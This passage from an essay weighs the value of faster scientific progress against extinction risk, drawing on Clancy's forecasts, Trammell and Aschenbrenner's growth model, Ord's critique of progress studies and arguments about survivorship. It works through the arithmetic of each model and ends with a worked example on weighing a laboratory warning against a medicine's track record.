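The 25% in Clancy's calculation rests on his reasons for preferring the superforecasters. First, participants also had to predict what others would say, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Second, people who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity. Those dangers have little to do with each other, so Clancy suspects these people are pessimistic in general. He also thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe.

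His remaining reason was the experts' track record, about which he had little evidence. In one earlier exercise, biological weapons experts and futurists gave probabilities that implied about 2.75 biological attacks by the groups in question between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* has since provided better evidence, from the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

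The superforecasters and the experts made different mistakes. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. They put only a 2.3% chance on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts put it at 8.6%. On climate technology, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

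These results don't support Clancy's extra trust in the superforecasters or show that the biosecurity experts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The results don't affect Clancy's first two reasons. But the superforecasters' errors about AI are a problem for him, because he expects the time of perils to come partly from AI that teaches people laboratory skills they would otherwise need years to learn. Forecasters who underestimated AI may have underestimated that danger too.

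If we trusted the two groups equally, the chance that faster science is a mistake would rise from 6.25% to 12.5%, and the reversal point would fall to between 800 and 4,000 years. Even with Clancy's three-to-one weights, averaging the two forecasts would put the yearly extinction risk at about 1 in 17,000, 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Preferring the more reassuring forecast is therefore a much weaker reason to ignore extinction than it first appears.

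### Hurrying through the danger

One strong argument for progress is that faster science might end the danger sooner, contrary to Clancy's third condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology can lower the total risk of extinction even if it raises near-term risk.

Suppose each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. We face that risk for as long as we remain at that level, so moving faster means facing it for less time. In symbols, if A is the level of technology, the total risk X is

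X = ∫ (yearly risk at level A ÷ speed at which technology passes level A) dA

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). For example, if humanity needs 50 years to pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk, the chance of extinction is 39%. If it moves twice as fast, the chance is 22%.

Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model, because a civilisation that stays at any level of technology with some danger will eventually be destroyed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

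The argument works only if the danger eventually declines, since otherwise extinction is certain however fast technology advances. The two economists give a reason to expect a decline. As in Jones's model, a year of life becomes worth more to people as they grow richer, so they should give up an increasing share of their income for safety. Yearly risk would first rise with technology and then fall. This requires utility to flatten quickly enough as people grow richer, which means that γ, Jones's measure of its curvature, must be above 1.

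In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the current yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it points in the opposite direction from Clancy's main result. In Clancy's main model, something outside academic science, such as transformative AI, ends the danger on its own schedule, so faster science starts the danger sooner without ending it sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, both the start and the end come sooner.

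Clancy gives some evidence for the second picture. The US institute that studies infectious diseases got large funding increases after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism. By mid-2020, about one new scientific paper in 20 concerned Covid-19. The biosecurity experts in the tournament also expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity to fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% in the second half of the century, if the world doesn't change radically in the meantime.

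But science would very quickly have to become good at reducing the risk of extinction. Clancy calculates that if a reform puts science a year ahead without ending the perils sooner, it must also cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to lower the total risk. By comparison, a year of science normally reduces ordinary mortality by about 0.26%.

### Where hurrying fails

The argument for speed works only for dangers that last as long as a technology exists. Other dangers come from developing the technology. If humanity performs ten experiments that each have a 5% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 40% whether the experiments take 50 years or 25. Never performing them avoids the risk completely. If hurrying made scientists careless and raised the risk of each experiment to 8%, the total would be 57%.

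Superintelligence may carry both kinds of danger, as advanced AI does in Gan's model. In that model, slowing down reduces the danger of each new advance only if researchers use the time to make it safer.

The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. If vaccine development and pathogen engineering speed up equally, the world passes through the same stages sooner, but if only pathogen engineering speeds up, the world faces new viruses with only the vaccines it already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time rather than with technology, and speeding up technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

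The same point supports delaying some technologies. In Gan's scenario, developing advanced AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and then develops AI along the original path, the risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as Gan assumes in his main estimate. These numbers rest on forecasters' judgments, but they show how a delay can be useful if safety research continues while the dangerous work is paused.

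Finally, richer societies have to spend their extra wealth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a government that makes the best trade-off between consumption and survival, but they acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley think real governments fall far short of this. Growiec and Prettner mention that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift to safety. Each country might leave the expensive precautions to others, as each AI developer may now be doing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

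### What if progress brings the end forward?

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord finds a gap in the basic argument for progress. He considers what would happen if every kind of progress, including moral and political progress, came a year earlier. People would have a higher quality of life at every date, which would clearly be an improvement if humanity's future were endless. But humanity will end some day, so the value of bringing progress forward depends on whether doing so changes when humanity ends.

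Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 units of welfare, or 60 in total. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year makes those years worth 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, or 65 in total. But if people will destroy themselves with something they invent in the last year, advancing progress also brings that invention a year sooner. They then get only four years, worth 11, 12, 13 and 14, or 50 in total, because they lose the year worth 10 without gaining the one worth 15.

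Ord says we can't tell which case we are in from historians' evidence of how much progress has improved people's lives, because that evidence shows that the curve has risen but not what will end it. He does not claim that progress is bad, and his argument does not favour stopping it, because a poor world that stays poor may be worse than one that grows rich and ends early.

*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* records the reply that the argument assumes a zero discount rate. Discounting does change the answer. At 2% a year, bringing everything forward is worthwhile even if the end also comes sooner, provided that the discounted value of the whole future is more than 51 times the value of the present year. A long future in which life keeps improving would pass that test. Ord is unimpressed, because progress would then be good only if we assume that the people who lose the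 final year matter less than we do, and a utilitarian who counts everyone equally has to agree with him.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that faster progress could give humanity more years, as well as better ones, if it shortens our time in danger. Ord would welcome such an argument but notes that it differs from the argument based on technology's good record. That record is one of improving lives, so the new argument needs further evidence that technology also makes extinction less likely.

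### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Someone might look for that evidence in humanity's survival through about 80 years with nuclear weapons, and most of that time with modern biology as well.

Eighty years is a short record for judging rare events. By the rule for independent trials used to judge whether a product is safe, 80 years without extinction lets us be 95% confident only that the yearly risk has been below about 4%. The record can't help us choose between the forecasts in Clancy's report, because survival would have been very likely at either level of risk. Humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving if the yearly risk had been 1 in 4,375 throughout, and a 99.99% chance if it had been 1 in 625,000. Both forecasts also concern a danger that hasn't begun yet.

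The record may be even weaker evidence because only survivors can look back on it. The Brookhaven physicists' appeal to the Earth's survival had the same flaw. If a thousand planets each invented nuclear weapons and ran a 1% risk of extinction every year, about 450 would still have people on them after 80 years. All those people would look back on an unbroken record of survival, as would everyone on a thousand planets with no risk. Our own survival is therefore poor evidence about the risk. Some philosophers conclude that it is no evidence at all, while others think it is some evidence, because we would have been less likely to be here if the risk had been high.

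The record is much better evidence about harms smaller than extinction. Famines, factory explosions and pandemics leave survivors who can count the dead, and the number of deaths over the past two centuries is small compared with the number of lives technology has saved. Clancy's conclusion is likewise robust when he compares ordinary deaths with ordinary benefits, which have a long historical record, but it becomes fragile when he adds extinction, because there is no history to draw on.

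History is a better guide to natural dangers. Researchers cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner used the long record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammals to put the natural risk of human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year. So technology has little natural extinction risk left to remove, and a civilisation that avoided destroying itself might last far longer than any of Clancy's reversal points.

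### From technology in general to one technology

Technology as a whole can also have a good record even if one kind of technology has a terrible one. Suppose 999 inventions each produce one unit of benefit and one more causes a loss of 500 units. The average invention is still beneficial, so we should welcome a new one if we know nothing else about it. But if we can see that it resembles the harmful one, the average is no longer the best guide to its likely effects.

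Clancy's estimate is an average of this kind, and he uses it for policies that affect science as a whole. A government that admits more foreign scientists or improves peer review cannot choose which discoveries will follow. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Clancy's own example is video games, which created a market for chips that do many calculations at once. Nobody regulating video games could have foreseen that those chips, together with the huge amount of text people put online, would later make large language models possible.

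The presumption is therefore strongest for broad support of science, where there is little specific evidence to use instead. It is much weaker for an experiment that makes a flu virus more contagious, because people can see the danger in advance and stop that experiment without stopping science. Clancy himself makes an exception for gain-of-function research. Even von Neumann thought that people could keep dangerous knowledge separate for about five years, and Clancy points out that a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is close.

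Superintelligence is an even less typical invention. Earlier machines did not make plans of their own or improve their successors, and a failure in one of them seldom threatened everyone. People who argue from the general record can answer that critics have wrongly called many technologies unprecedented. That answer has some force, since a warning is weaker evidence the more often people also issue it about harmless technologies.

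The islanders' virus shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the record of similar medicines suggests that 1 in 1,000 would kill everyone. A laboratory test then gives a warning that is 20 times as likely for a deadly virus as for a safe one. The islanders should raise their estimate to about 2%, which is still below the break-even risk of 2.4%, so the plain analysis favours release. If the warning is 50 times as likely for a deadly virus, the estimate rises to 4.8% and they should hold back. The threshold for holding back is a warning 25 times as likely for a deadly virus. With a worse record, such as 1 deadly medicine in 100, a warning 2.5 times as likely would be enough to stop the release.
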